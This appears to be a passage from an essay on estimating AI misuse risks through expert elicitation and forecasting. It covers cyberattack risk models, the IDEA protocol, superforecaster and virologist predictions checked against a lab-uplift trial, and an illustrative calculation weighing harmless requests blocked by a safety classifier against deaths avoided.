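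These averages are a poor basis for a threshold. A few high answers can dominate a mean. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 50%, the mean is about 5%. An expert who answered in whole percentage points could give nothing between zero and 1%, which is a thousand times the threshold of 0.001%. The catastrophic level also puts a $100 billion loss in the same category as human extinction, so no single value for the benefit of prevention fits the whole category. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together.

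Breaking a catastrophe into steps lets experts answer narrower questions. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divided a cyberattack on a large company into six components: the number of criminal groups, how often they try, their chances of success at three stages, and the damage. Their pilot covered one stage, creating and deploying malware, which they assumed succeeds 25% of the time without AI. Seven cybersecurity experts saw the hardest hacking exercise that a hypothetical language model could solve, then estimated the chance of success at this stage with the model's help.

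The researchers used a protocol called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that experts first make estimates alone and give their reasons, then discuss them and estimate again, without having to agree. In the pilot, discussion lowered one expert's estimate for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30%. The researchers still had to exclude answers from two experts who had misunderstood the question.

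The estimates were 30% to 35% for the models available at the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Two discussion groups disagreed about such a model. One thought it would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought performance on isolated exercises is weak evidence about messy real attacks. If nothing else changed, 40% to 65% would multiply the expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6. That range is modest for one component, but the six estimates are multiplied together, so if each were too high by a factor of two, the final figure would be 64 times too high.

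Eliciting estimates from experts takes weeks or months, and attackers may have changed their methods by then. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. One ransomware model required 50 sets of these estimates from each expert. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines whether language models could stand in for the experts, but cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and were biased upwards.

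Researchers can rarely check such forecasts, but Parry, Williams and colleagues could, because a randomised trial was testing whether language models helped novices with three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete all three tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

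| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the tasks, but their forecasts were furthest from the results, although there were so few virologists that the difference from the other groups could be chance. Experts have also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. A panel can thus underestimate how well models will do on tests and overestimate how much they help in a laboratory.

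Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. After learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts, respondents lowered the median to 0.2% and their answers moved closer together. They may have become more accurate or just copied one another.

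Such forecasts can still help people to judge a classifier by putting the trade-off in terms the public can understand. The institute's experts put the annual risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get past and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. If, for illustration, a tenth of it were due to a classifier that blocks ten million harmless requests a year, the company would block about 118,000 harmless requests for each death avoided. If each block took five minutes of a user's time, users would lose about five working years per death avoided.

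Because forecasters disagree about the outbreak risk, this figure is uncertain too. If the reduction were proportional to the risk, using 1% instead of the median forecast of 0.3% would lower the figure to about a year and a half per death, and using 0.005% would raise it to almost 300 years. Someone who would accept 300 years can support the classifier without deciding which forecasters are right, and someone who would not accept a year and a half can reject it. Anyone whose limit lies in between needs a better estimate of the risk.
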